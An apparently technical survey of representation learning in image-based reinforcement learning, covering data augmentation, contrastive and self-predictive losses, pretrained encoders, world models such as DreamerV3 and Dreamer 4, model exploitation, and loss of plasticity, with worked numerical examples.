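*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), known as RAD, tested how much augmentation alone could improve performance. It added augmentation to soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. This improved SAC's performance from pixels fourfold on the Control Suite after both 100,000 and 500,000 steps, without a world model or any additional loss. DrQ, from *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), combines SAC with a convolutional encoder and random shifts. Its successor DrQ-v2, from *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021),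 replaces SAC with a method based on DDPG. According to Kim and colleagues, DrQ-v2 became the standard starting point for later work.

All of this relies on what Ma and colleagues call optimality invariance, the assumption that the altered picture calls for the same action as the original. This is reasonable for a camera that watches a robot from the side, but only roughly true for a camera fixed to a car. If 84 pixels span a 90-degree view, moving the picture four pixels sideways has about the same effect as turning the car by four or five degrees. Training on such shifts pushes the network to treat those headings as the same. Random color changes can similarly teach a driving agent to ignore the difference between a red light and a green one.

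### Contrastive learning

CURL adds a second loss that needs no reward. The algorithm cuts two random windows from the same observation and trains the encoder to give them similar latent vectors. It also trains the encoder to give different vectors to windows from other observations in the same training batch. A standard form of this contrastive loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(q, k⁺)) / ( exp(s(q, k⁺)) + Σ exp(s(q, k⁻)) ) ]

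where q is the latent vector of one window, k⁺ is that of its partner, each k⁻ comes from a different observation, and s measures similarity. If q has a similarity of 1 to its partner and to three other vectors, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the similarity to the partner rises to 4, the fraction becomes 54.6/62.8 = 0.87 and the loss drops to 0.14. CURL trains the encoder on this loss and the reinforcement learning loss together. *Depth-CUPRL* (2022), which adapts CURL for drones, credits it with a significant gain in data efficiency over earlier methods that learn from pixels.

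The contrastive loss rewards any feature that distinguishes one observation from another. In a bare simulated scene, the pose of the body is nearly the only thing that varies, so the encoder has to capture it. If a television is playing behind the body, its picture identifies each observation just as well. Two crops of the same observation show the same television picture, so the loss doesn't discourage the encoder from relying on it.

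### Predicting future latent vectors

Self-Predictive Representations (SPR) trains the encoder on what happens next. It encodes the current observation as z₀. A small dynamics network h then takes z₀ and the agent's action and predicts the next latent vector, and it repeats this from its own prediction:

ẑ₁ = h(z₀, a₀), ẑ₂ = h(ẑ₁, a₁), and so on for K steps

Meanwhile a separate target encoder turns the images that the agent actually received into latent vectors. Small extra layers shorten the predicted and actual vectors before the comparison. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the loss, which in simplified notation is

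L = − Σ cos(predicted vector k steps ahead, actual vector k steps ahead), for k = 1 to K

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96. With K = 5, which later methods adopted from SPR, perfect predictions give a loss of −5.

An encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same vector. The reinforcement learning loss discourages this, because a constant vector can't distinguish images that lead to different returns. A subtler weakness is that self-prediction favors features with a predictable future, so it provides little training signal for representing a pedestrian who may step into the road at any moment.

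*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) introduced SPR and reported the best results at the time on Atari with 100,000 steps. SPR still beat the previous best method when its developers switched off either augmentation or the prediction of future steps.

### How much of the gain comes from augmentation

CURL's two windows are a form of augmentation, so its results alone can't show that the gains come from the contrastive loss. RAD's fourfold gain without that loss suggested that the loss might contribute little. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* They extended CURL's joint training to many self-supervised losses, which need neither labels nor rewards, and compared the results with agents that used only augmentation. With the same data and augmentation,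 the extra losses brought no meaningful improvement. An evolutionary search for the best combination of losses didn't find a clearly better one either. No single loss or augmentation was best in every environment they tried, which included a real robot.

SPR's results are the main evidence on the other side, but they are mixed. SPR beat the earlier record without augmentation, so prediction must contribute something of its own. However, removing temporal prediction instead still left a version that beat the record, so better augmentation and a well-tuned agent were enough to do so. Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding data and augmentation fixed. Their conclusion covers only losses added to the encoder the way CURL does it, and leaves open whether attaching them differently would work.

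### Where these methods stand in 2026

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, attach the self-prediction loss differently. Their method, OG-SPR, predicts latent vectors five steps ahead, the next image, and the sum of the next three rewards. Two small linear layers, or adapters, sit between the shared representation and the self-prediction loss, so that the representation can benefit from the loss without having to satisfy it exactly. The full loss for the encoder and critic is

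L = value loss + 0.1 · image loss + 1.0 · short-term reward loss + 5.0 · self-prediction loss

They trained OG-SPR on 28 Control Suite tasks, with five runs per task, each started from a different random seed. After 500,000 decisions, its mean return was 626, compared with 510 for DrQ-v2 and 599 for MR.Q, a strong method from 2025 that also predicts latent vectors. The model-based methods DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 reached 536 and 485.

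V-Simba takes the opposite approach. Kim and colleagues kept SAC and random shifts, added no predictive loss, and redesigned the network, mainly with layers that keep its internal values within a stable range. They tested it on 29 tasks, 18 of them from the Control Suite, using five seeds and the same settings for every task. Liu and colleagues' 28 tasks include the same 18, and both studies allow 500,000 decisions per task, with each action held for two simulator steps, so their results can be roughly compared. The V-Simba figure below is Kim and colleagues' reported average over three seeds, and the others are averages of Liu and colleagues' published scores for the same tasks.

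| Method | What trains the encoder, besides value error on shifted images | Mean return on 18 shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | nothing | 340 |
| MR.Q | predicting latent vectors, rewards and the end of an episode | 462 |
| V-Simba | nothing, but the network is redesigned | 467 |
| OG-SPR | predicting latent vectors, the next image and short-term reward | 492 |

A better network without predictive losses thus does about as well as MR.Q. OG-SPR is ahead by 25 points, but this is less than the 75-point spread Kim and colleagues report for V-Simba, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

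Liu and colleagues ran ablations that removed one part of their method at a time. The results bear on the dispute about augmentation because every version kept the random shifts. Removing self-prediction lowered the mean return over the 28 tasks from 626 to 608. Keeping self-prediction but removing the adapters lowered it to 597. By this measure, attaching a self-prediction loss directly to the representation was worse than having no such loss, which fits what Li and colleagues found.

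Liu and colleagues also report scores relative to DrQ-v2. On average, OG-SPR improves on random play by 5.05 times as much as DrQ-v2 does, but a few tasks that DrQ-v2 barely learns inflate this figure. In humanoid-walk, for example, OG-SPR scores 15 and DrQ-v2 scores 2 out of a possible 1,000, which is too low for either to be walking. The average over the middle half of the tasks is 1.61. With four times as much experience, OG-SPR reaches 316 on humanoid-walk and DrQ-v2 reaches 19, so the advantage is real on that task. OG-SPR is also slower, taking 14.2 hours for one training run on the cheetah compared with 5.7 for DrQ-v2.

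Progress has been smaller on Atari. Liu and colleagues score each game so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. With 100,000 steps, OG-SPR's mean score is 0.81, and SPR, a method from 2020, has a mean of 0.66. But when the mean covers only the middle half of the games, so that a few very high scores can't distort it, OG-SPR gets 0.42 and SPR gets 0.43.

The gap between learning from images and learning from exact measurements has narrowed on some tasks. Kim and colleagues tested V-Simba on three tasks with a simulated robotic hand, such as opening a door, that reward only success. V-Simba learned them from images alone, while DrM, an earlier leading method, learned nothing useful with the same amount of training, even though it also received the robot's sensor readings. V-Simba's success rate averaged 73% over three seeds, and results on the hammer task varied widely between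 runs. On the hardest Control Suite bodies, no method that learns from images comes close to the maximum return. OG-SPR's return is 90 out of 1,000 on dog-run, in which a simulated dog with 38 controls has to run. Kim and colleagues expect that closing the gap will take progress in both algorithms and networks.

### Encoders pretrained on other images

A pretrained encoder has already learned from a large collection of photographs or videos. In the simplest arrangement, its weights stay frozen and reinforcement learning trains only the layers after it, so the agent doesn't have to learn visual features from reward. But the encoder's original loss, which had nothing to do with the agent's task, determined which details it keeps.

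A frozen, pretrained encoder can work well in model-free learning. Echchahed and Castro report that combining DrQ-v2 with a frozen network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, significantly improved generalization to difficult new settings. Training the encoder further on the task made performance worse. They also report that pretraining on images and video carries over to a range of target tasks, while pretraining on a particular reward helps in similar environments but does poorly in different ones.

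*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) found no such benefit for model-based agents. The researchers put frozen encoders into DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, with one trainable linear layer after each, and trained the agents on ten movement, object-handling and navigation tasks. The encoders included CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and VC-1, which its developers built for robot control. Agents that learned their own encoder from scratch were in most cases at least as data-efficient as those with pretrained encoders. They also did better overall in tests with colors, sizes and object arrangements held back from training. Even encoders pretrained on images from the same tasks did worse than encoders learned from scratch.

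To find out why, Schneider and colleagues examined the world models on a pendulum swing-up task. Agents with frozen encoders predicted future latent vectors about as well as the others but were generally worse at predicting reward. Across encoders, larger reward errors correlated with lower task performance (−0.66), while latent prediction errors correlated only weakly with performance (−0.22). This suggests that the frozen encoders had discarded or scrambled details that determine the reward, though the analysis covers only one task.

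The title of *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disputes the 2024 conclusion. In *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) got good results with a model-based agent by pretraining more than the encoder and leaving every part trainable. They trained a world model on Something-Something-V2, a collection of short videos without action labels, then continued training it on each task.

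Wang and colleagues argue that methods that predict or reconstruct pixels favor whatever fills most of the picture, such as buildings, and neglect small things that matter, such as a distant pedestrian. Their contrastive loss compares frames across different time gaps. With a short gap, only frames close together count as a match, so the encoder has to register fast changes, while longer gaps make it register slower ones. A second loss covers whatever stays still. The agents learned faster and finished with higher scores than a version without pretraining, and they outperformed DreamerV3 on robot arm tasks, simulated driving, and Control Suite tasks with randomized graphics. Each result comes from five runs.

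Pretraining seems to help, though not always, when the encoder's features suit the task or when training can still adapt them. Further training hurt the ImageNet encoder in DrQ-v2 but was part of a method that worked in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### What a high score leaves out

To check what their encoders had retained, Liu and colleagues also froze each trained encoder and fitted a linear probe, a single layer that predicts the body's positions and velocities from the latent vector. A low error means this information is easy to read out. The table gives the return first and the probe's error second, for the full method and for versions that each omit one of its losses.

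| Task | Full OG-SPR | Without next-image prediction | Without self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog-trot | 105; 0.80 | 79; 0.80 | 62; 0.98 |
| humanoid-walk | 15; 0.67 | 12; 0.67 | 2; 1.12 |
| quadruped-walk | 837; 0.57 | 679; 0.56 | 795; 1.85 |
| cheetah-run | 780; 0.04 | 684; 0.04 | 854; 3.73 |

On cheetah-run, the agent with the highest return had by far the worst representation by this measure, with about 100 times the error of the full method. On quadruped-walk, the version without self-prediction had more than three times the error of the version without next-image prediction, but a higher return. An agent can therefore run very well even when a linear probe can hardly recover the position of the agent's body from its representation. The representation may still contain this information in a form that a linear layer can't read, or the agent may not need it to run.

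Two encoders can also earn the same return from different features. If a simulated cart always casts a shadow directly below it, one encoder may locate the cart by its outline and another by its shadow, and both agents will balance the pole equally well until the light moves. The probe would not distinguish them either, since both latent vectors contain the cart's position. None of the 28 tasks includes a bystander or anything else that people would want the agent to notice but the reward ignores, so the scores don't measure whether an encoder would keep information about such things.

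## Training experiments on agents that predict what they will see

SPR and OG-SPR use their predictions only to improve the encoder. A world model's predictions can also replace the environment for part of training, so that the policy learns from predicted sequences. The agent then needs less experience in the environment, and training a robot could also be safer because predicted collisions cause no damage. But errors in the model's predictions also affect what the policy learns.

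### The parts of a world model

The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series from Google DeepMind. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published the third version, DreamerV3, in the journal Nature. Its world model has five parts:

- The sequence model keeps a running memory h, which it updates from the previous memory, latent vector and action.
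- The encoder turns the current image, together with h, into a latent vector z.
- The dynamics predictor estimates z from h alone, without the image.
- Two small predictors use h and z to estimate the reward and whether the episode continues.
- The decoder redraws the image from h and z.

Once the dynamics predictor can replace the encoder, the model can run without camera images. The predictor outputs probabilities for z, the algorithm samples z from them, the policy picks an action, the sequence model updates h, and the cycle repeats. Because z is sampled, a ball that might bounce either way bounces up in some imagined sequences and down in others. The decoder serves only to train the other parts, and many world models don't have one.

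The training loss is

L = prediction loss + 1.0 · dynamics loss + 0.1 · representation loss

The prediction loss penalizes errors in the redrawn image, the reward and the continuation estimate. The other two losses measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's probabilities q for z and the dynamics predictor's probabilities p, which is the sum of q · ln(q/p) over the possible values of z. If the predictor gives a ball equal chances of going left and right, and the encoder then receives the image and assigns 90% to left, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The dynamics loss trains the predictor to match the encoder's probabilities, while the representation loss trains the encoder to produce vectors that are easier to predict.

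Weighting the representation loss too heavily would destroy information, since a vector that never changes is perfectly predictable. DreamerV3 therefore gives it a low weight and switches both losses off whenever the gap is below 1. A fifty-fifty event, such as a pedestrian stepping out or not, creates a gap of at most ln 2 = 0.69, so the encoder can record it without being penalized if everything else in the scene is predictable. According to Hafner and colleagues, complex scenes need more pressure toward predictability, while simple graphics in which single pixels matter need less. Combining the low weight with the threshold let them use the same settings for both.

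### Training a policy on imagined sequences

To train the policy, DreamerV3 encodes stored real observations and runs the model forward 15 steps from each, with the actor choosing the actions. A critic estimates the value of whatever would follow. The return at each imagined step is

R = r + 0.997 · c · (0.05 · v + 0.95 · R′)

where r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, v is the critic's estimate, and R′ is the return from the next imagined step. If r = 0, v = 5 and R′ = 6, then R = 0.997 × 5.95 = 5.93. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its return is higher than the critic expected. In Atari, 15 decisions last one second, so the critic has to account for everything later.

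DreamerV3 uses only the actor when it acts in the real environment, without looking ahead. Its predecessor PlaNet planned with the model before each action, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a policy trained in imagination can retain the model's biases even if it never uses the model again.

### DreamerV3's results

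Hafner and colleagues used one configuration for more than 150 tasks in eight domains. These are the results for five of the domains with images:

| Tasks | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 200 million frames | beat MuZero, which plans by tree search, with a fraction of the computation |
| 16 ProcGen games with randomized levels | 50 million frames | beat PPG, a method tuned for them |
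| 30 DMLab tasks in 3D | 100 million frames | beat two methods that had ten times as much data |
| 26 Atari games | 400,000 frames | beat SPR but not EfficientZero, a more complex method |
| 20 Control Suite tasks | 1 million steps | beat DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 |

Others have since overtaken the Control Suite result, including OG-SPR in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

In an ablation on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value errors or the image reconstruction errors from changing the representation learned by DreamerV3's encoder. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction errors, whereas DQN learns its representation from value errors. DreamerV3 therefore largely represents information that helps it reconstruct the image.

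The hardest test was finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from a log to the diamond. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. No agent trained with the three comparison methods found any. An earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reports that the trained agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The agents also had help, because blocks broke faster than in the normal game, single commands crafted items, and the agents received their health and inventory as numbers. Each lost heart reduced the reward by 0.01, so an agent that lost all ten would lose a tenth of one milestone's reward, plus whatever it could still have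 earned in that episode.

### Strong agents with weak models

An agent's high score doesn't show that its world model is accurate. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, retrained five world-model agents, froze each model and tested it separately. They first connected the frozen models to an outside policy that had learned on the real game. In the predicted frames, balls disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle vanished, and one model responded wrongly to the policy's actions. The models had produced consistent sequences with their own agents' policies, probably because each model had learned mainly from situations that its own agent's policy reached.

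Lu and colleagues then used the agent's own algorithm to train a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, and tested each policy in real Pong. The first player to score 21 points wins, so returns range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
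| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the drops are between 15 and 40 points. Lu and colleagues also extended the test from Pong to 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND. For each agent, the new policies did worse in at least 22 games.

### Why reconstruction can lose the ball

A ball of 2 by 2 pixels covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 image, or 0.06%. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the decoder leaves out a white ball on a black background, the squared error is 1 at each of the four pixels. An error of 0.024 at every pixel, about six of the 256 brightness levels, gives the same total. An unweighted pixel loss therefore penalizes a barely visible change in the background as much as a missing ball, even though the game can't be played without the ball.

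Lu and colleagues added a second loss that averages the squared error over only the ball's pixels, which they located with SAM2, an image segmentation program. If the ordinary loss averages over the whole image and the new one has a weight of 0.1, each pixel of a four-pixel ball counts about 177 times as much as before. They trained every model with and without this loss on the same 100,000 recorded steps, three times each, then trained the same kind of policy on the images each model generated.

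The extra loss raised the average return in real Pong by 5.8 points for DreamerV3, 8.6 for DIAMOND, 12.0 for TWISTER and 11.7 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21, as its main fault was a poor response to actions, which a clearer ball doesn't fix. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues chose the weight of the new loss for each model using that model's score on this same test. Even the best average return was −1.0, so the unclear ball was only part of the problem. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters.

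Distractors create the reverse problem. A television that fills a quarter of the image has 441 times as many pixels as the ball, so reconstruction strongly rewards storing its picture. The representation loss discourages storing a picture that is hard to predict, but it has a tenth of the weight of the reconstruction loss. In the Deep Bisimulation for Control experiments, reconstruction lost its lead once natural videos played in the background. But DreamerV3 beat PPG on ProcGen, whose levels contain visual distractions, so reconstruction doesn't always fail when distractors are present.

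### Models that never redraw the image

An agent can instead predict only what its task needs. TD-MPC2 predicts latent vectors, rewards and values, and plans each action by using them to compare candidate action sequences. *MuDreamer* (2024) removes image reconstruction from DreamerV3. The size of an object in the picture no longer determines how much it counts, but Wang and colleagues note in their safety survey that what such models keep now depends largely on the reward, the task and the search targets. A model is likely to represent a small ball that decides the score, but it may leave out a large bystander who doesn't affect it. According to Hafner and colleagues, TD-MPC2's code also applies data augmentation and frame stacking to images, and its performance depends on these techniques.

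Joint-embedding models use neither pixels nor rewards as targets. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder and a predictor together on recorded images and actions, with the loss

L = ‖predicted next z − actual next z‖² + 0.1 · SIGReg

With only the first term, the encoder could give every image the same vector. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the latent vectors in each batch toward a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, which identical vectors can't have. To act, the agent encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions that it predicts will lead to a final vector close to the goal's.

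LeWorldModel outperformed two other joint-embedding models at pushing a block into position and at reaching with a two-joint arm. One of them, DINO-WM, uses a large pretrained encoder and was slightly better at moving a cube in 3D, but LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster. Both other models did better on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple environment has too little variety for the model's 192 latent numbers to follow a bell-shaped distribution.

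They also tested what information the latent vector retained. A small nonlinear network could recover the block's angle from it almost perfectly (correlation 0.99), and a linear one did slightly worse (0.90). A decoder trained afterwards on the cube task produced pictures that showed the overall scene but not the exact angle of the robot's gripper, though the decoder itself may be partly responsible for that loss.

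In another test, Maes and colleagues made an object suddenly jump to a new place or change color, then measured how far the model's predictions were from what followed. The prediction error rose significantly after jumps in all three environments, but not after color changes. An alarm based on this error could therefore miss a warning light that turns from green to red.

### Imagined successes

Training a policy in a model favors plans that the model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Suppose 100 plans are each worth exactly 10, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 15. With 10,000 plans, the highest estimate will be nearly 18, but that plan will still be worth 10. Searching more plans therefore widens the gap between the chosen plan's estimated and real value.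 This problem is called model exploitation, in which the policy learns behavior that succeeds in the model but not in the real environment.

If a model of Pong makes the ball disappear after a particular kind of shot, the policy may learn to play that shot whenever it can, because the opponent can't hit the ball back and the agent can't miss it. This could explain the low scores of Lu and colleagues' new policies, but the scores would also be low if the missing ball had left the policies with nothing to learn from. Comparing each policy's imagined return with its real one would help to distinguish these explanations, since only exploiting the model's error would produce a high imagined return.

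Most world-model agents correct such errors by alternating between imagination and real experience. The policy tries the shot in the real game and loses the point, and the model then learns from the recording. Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters by freezing the model partway through training while the policy kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus didn't get worse, and STORM's results followed no clear pattern. Continual correction therefore explains part of the gap between agents and their models. A physical robot, though, has to make each mistake before its model can be corrected.

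### Dreamer 4 and longer predictions

Dreamer 4 doesn't get these corrections. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, without letting it interact with the game. They replaced DreamerV3's recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, and trained it to recover clean latent vectors from noisy ones. The agent first learned to imitate the human players, then improved through reinforcement learning in imagination.

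Two parts of this design limit exploitation. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitated behavior, where the model has the most data. The dynamics model also learns only from evenly sampled recordings. Training it on the recordings of successful players used for imitation as well could have made it predict success too often.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. An agent built on the pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3 made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's diamond rate isn't directly comparable to DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had twice as much time per episode but had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard without the shortcuts.

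Any model that builds on its own predictions will accumulate errors. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total after n steps is 0.01 · (1.1ⁿ − 1)/0.1. This is 0.32 after 15 steps and 7.2 after 45, so tripling the number of steps makes the error more than 20 times as large. DreamerV3 limits this error by predicting only 15 steps ahead. LeWorldModel limits it by carrying out only the first few actions of a plan before replanning from a new image.

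Dreamer 4 reduces the prediction errors themselves. Hafner and colleagues found that networks trained to predict the direction from noise to the clean data make subtle errors that build up from frame to frame, so they trained theirs to predict the clean data. They scored the generated videos by Fréchet video distance, which is lower when the videos resemble real ones. Predicting the clean data barely improved the score, from 329 to 326, but also measuring the loss on the clean data lowered it to 151. Giving more weight to less noisy examples reduced it to 102. The score covers whole videos, so it doesn't show how quickly errors grow within one.

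They also had a person play inside the model. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model that tended to add large structures nobody had built. Items in the inventory still sometimes changed by themselves. The model's context also covers only 9.6 seconds, so a monster out of view for longer than that may be gone when the player turns around.

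### Hazards that the task doesn't need

Wang and colleagues distinguish a representation that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. The delivery robot's reward does not depend on people, so a model trained only to predict that reward can learn a representation that is sufficient for the task but omits a person in the corridor. A model that reconstructs images will probably represent a nearby person, who fills much of the image, but may omit a hand that covers four pixels.

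The experiments above measured rewards, goals reached and the quality of predictions, but none measured harm that the reward didn't account for. Hafner and colleagues recommend offline training for robots because running a half-trained policy can be dangerous, but they tested Dreamer 4's policy only in Minecraft. In the robot experiment, people steered a simulated arm inside the model. The arm moved plausibly, but the experiment didn't test whether a policy trained in the model would be safe on a real arm.

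A safety test would have to compare the dangers a model predicts with those that occur. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) measure the errors of a model similar to LeWorldModel on held-out recordings, and plan with safety margins based on those errors. Their guarantee depends on errors during use resembling those measured on the recordings, and a policy can break this assumption by steering into situations the recordings don't cover.

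## Experiments on why image-trained networks stop learning

Networks trained by reinforcement learning often lose some of their ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The network keeps receiving images and updating its weights, but it fits new targets slowly or badly. Much of the research on this problem in image-based agents concerns the connection between the encoder and the layer after it.

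### Targets that keep moving

Q-learning targets change during training, unlike the label for a photograph of a cat in image classification. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, separate two causes. The data change because the agent visits different situations as its policy improves. The targets also include the network's own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. In the earlier Pong example, the target for "up" was 1.495. If later training raises the best estimate for the next image from 0.5 to 0.9, the target for the same recorded move rises to 1.891.

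In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving targets can damage a network even without a policy or a reward. They trained an image classifier on a set of small photographs and periodically shuffled the labels. The network recovered poorly after each shuffle, and a growing share of its units became nearly inactive.

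They argue that the shape of the representation affects how quickly a network learns. If the features feeding a final linear layer vary 100 times as much in one direction as in another, gradient descent takes about 100 times as many steps to correct an error in the second direction. By then the target may have moved again. Their remedy is SIGReg, the loss that LeWorldModel uses to spread latent vectors evenly in every direction. SIGReg sped up the classifier's recovery, and on ten Atari games it reduced the number of inactive units and improved final scores.

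### When values diverge

Bootstrapping can do more damage when it is combined with function approximation and off-policy data. Function approximation here means estimating values with a network instead of a table. Off-policy data is experience that doesn't match what the current policy would do, such as old recordings in a replay memory. Together, the three can make value estimates grow without limit, and researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

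A standard example has a single weight, w. The estimated value of situation A is w, and that of situation B is 2w. A always leads to B, and then the episode ends. Every reward is zero, so both true values are 0. Suppose w starts at 1 and the agent trains only on recordings of A. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for A is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98, so training raises w, which also raises the estimate for B and therefore the next target for A. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (1.98 − 1) = 1.098. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500.

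Training on B as often as on A would prevent this growth, because B's target is 0 and each correction there multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.6, which outweighs the growth from A. The growth also stops if the agent uses real returns as targets, or if a table stores the two values separately.

DQN meets all three conditions. Its target network slows the feedback but doesn't stop it. In the example, training against a fixed target moves w toward 1.98 times its old value, so the estimate can nearly double each time the algorithm copies the weights. Extreme overestimates are easy to detect. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so any higher estimate must be wrong, although lower estimates can be wrong too.

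### Dormant units

DQN's hidden units replace negative sums with zero. If a unit's sum is negative for every image, the unit is called dead: it always outputs zero, and its weights receive no training signal, so they stop changing. A dormant unit has an average output close to zero compared with others in its layer.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, give the usual dormancy score for unit i in a layer of H units:

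Sᵢ = average |hᵢ| / [ (1/H) · Σ average |hₖ| ]

Here hᵢ is the unit's output, the averages are over many inputs, and the sum is over all units k in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If four units have average outputs of 2.0, 1.0, 0.99 and 0.01, the layer's average is 1.0, so each unit's score equals its average output. With a threshold of 0.1, only the last unit is dormant. Because the score is relative to the layer's average, it doesn't change if all the layer's outputs shrink by the same factor.

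### From resets to gradients

In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias, in which an agent overfits to its earliest experiences and learns less from later ones. They countered it by periodically resetting part of the network to random weights. In 2023, Sokar and colleagues reported that dormant units build up during training, and proposed ReDo, which resets only those units. ReDo gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit can learn again and the network's output barely changes at the reset.

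Later work weakened the link between dormant units and lost plasticity. Norton (2026) reviews several such results in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*. Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that the number of dead units doesn't reliably predict how much plasticity a network has lost. Kooi and colleagues found in 2024 that agents with fewer dormant units didn't necessarily play better.

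Liu and colleagues argue that the dormancy score measures the wrong thing in newer networks. Some networks use units that multiply negative sums by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. A sum of −3 then gives an output of −0.03, so the unit looks dormant even though it still responds to its input and can learn. Normalization layers rescale outputs, and parallel branches add several outputs together, so it is hard to judge a single unit from the final numbers. Liu and colleagues propose GraMa, which keeps the form of the score but replaces each unit's average output with the average size of its gradient, the signal that training uses to change weights.

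One experiment, on a simulated walking dog, compared ReDo with the gradient-based measure GraMa in a recent network with branches and normalization. ReDo missed units that received little gradient and reset many that received plenty. This comparison takes GraMa as the standard, so it can't show on its own that GraMa is better. The agents' scores are more independent evidence. Resets guided by GraMa improved learning in several newer networks and worked about as well as ReDo in older, simpler ones.

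Wu and colleagues propose two mechanisms behind plasticity loss. First, a network that starts each round of learning from the previous round's weights can lose the ability to adjust its outputs for different inputs independently. Second, each new episode makes up a smaller share of the replay memory, 1/k after k episodes, so new experience affects the weights less. Their proof covers a simplified algorithm that fits its targets completely in every round and never discards data. In an agent with a fixed-size memory, the share stops shrinking once the memory is full.

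### The layer after the encoder

In the 2015 DQN, the dense layer after the encoder has 3,136 × 512 = 1,605,632 weights, about 95% of the network's roughly 1.7 million.

A more recent encoder called Impala has 15 layers, but its weights are distributed in a similar way. It flattens its final maps into one long list of numbers and feeds the list to a dense layer. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Impoola* that this layer holds 83.76% of the weights when the input is a 64 by 64 image. They became interested in the layer after a programming mistake removed nearly all of its weights and the agent still played well.

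Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why larger networks often do worse in reinforcement learning. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with an Impala encoder on 20 Atari games, using five runs per setting. When they made every layer four times as wide, scores fell, and a large share of units in the dense layer were dormant, compared with few in the convolutional layers. They then widened only the dense layer until the network had as many weights as the fully widened one, and scores fell by almost the same amount. Scores improved greatly when they added four blocks to the encoder, which processed the features further before they reached the wide dense layer.

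The proposed remedy is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average value. In DQN, this would turn 64 maps of 7 by 7 into 64 numbers and cut the dense layer from 1,605,632 weights to 32,768. Pooling raised the scores of widened networks and outperformed more complicated remedies, including pruning, weight decay and layer normalization. It also helped with DQN's original encoder and on the full set of 60 games. The pooled networks had fewer dormant units, but pooling also reduces the number of weights and makes the network less sensitive to position, so the experiments don't show that fewer dormant units caused the higher scores.

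Randomly removing a fixed share of a network's weights before training can also help. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) found that large networks with weights removed this way received up to 40% more reward on difficult control tasks than full networks of the same size. However, their main tests used exact measurements instead of images.

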